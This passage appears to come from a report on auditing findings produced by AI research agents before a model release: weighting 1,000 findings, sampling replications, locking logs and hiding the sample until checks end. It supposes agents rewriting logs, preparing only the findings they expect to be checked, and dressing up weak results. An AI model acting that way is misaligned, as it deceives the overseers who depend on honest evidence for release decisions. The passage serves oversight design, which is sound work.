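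A better choice would be two people working separately: a member of the release committee, who knows what the decision depends on, and an outside evaluator, who has no stake in the release. For each finding, they would judge how much weaker the argument for release would be if the finding were false, without considering how likely that is, since likelihood is a separate judgment. An agent could draft a map of which findings support which conclusions, and the two assessors could correct it.

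They can first divide the 1,000 points among the main parts of the argument, such as 300 for the monitor and 200 for the tests of dangerous abilities, and then divide each part's share among the findings that support it. This way they don't need to judge 1,000 findings one by one, and they can see whether any part of the argument has no finding to support it.

Where the assessors disagree, the laboratory can use the higher weight and keep the limit at 50. If this raises the total for the 988 smaller findings from 600 to 720 points, the sample grows from 36 to 44 replications. The disagreement then adds 320 hours of work, which gives the assessors a reason to discuss their largest differences first.

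### When to reveal the selection

Researchers who know early which findings the checkers will examine can tidy those up and neglect the rest. In a comprehension audit, the auditors prepare in secret and meet the team soon after notifying it, so that nobody has time to cram. If they haven't met by the deadline, the work goes on hold until they do, as if it had failed the audit.

The order of events matters even more for findings, because an agent could rewrite a log in seconds. The laboratory should first lock the code, data and logs of all 1,000 findings where the agents cannot edit them. The assessors then fix the weights. Someone draws the sample only after that, using a random number that neither the researchers nor the checkers can influence. The checkers learn the selection immediately. The researchers learn it when the checkers need to question them, and the agents do not need to learn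 it until the checks are over.

The checkers must keep every finding they draw. If the researchers cannot supply missing raw data by a fixed deadline, the finding counts as false. Under the plan with 36 replications, one such finding raises the upper limit to 79 points.

The laboratory can't keep secret which 12 findings are key, because anyone who understands the release decision can guess most of them. The agents may take extra care with those findings, which is welcome if it makes the findings more accurate. But they may also make a weak result look more convincing, so the replicators should work from the written claim and design their own test before reading the report.
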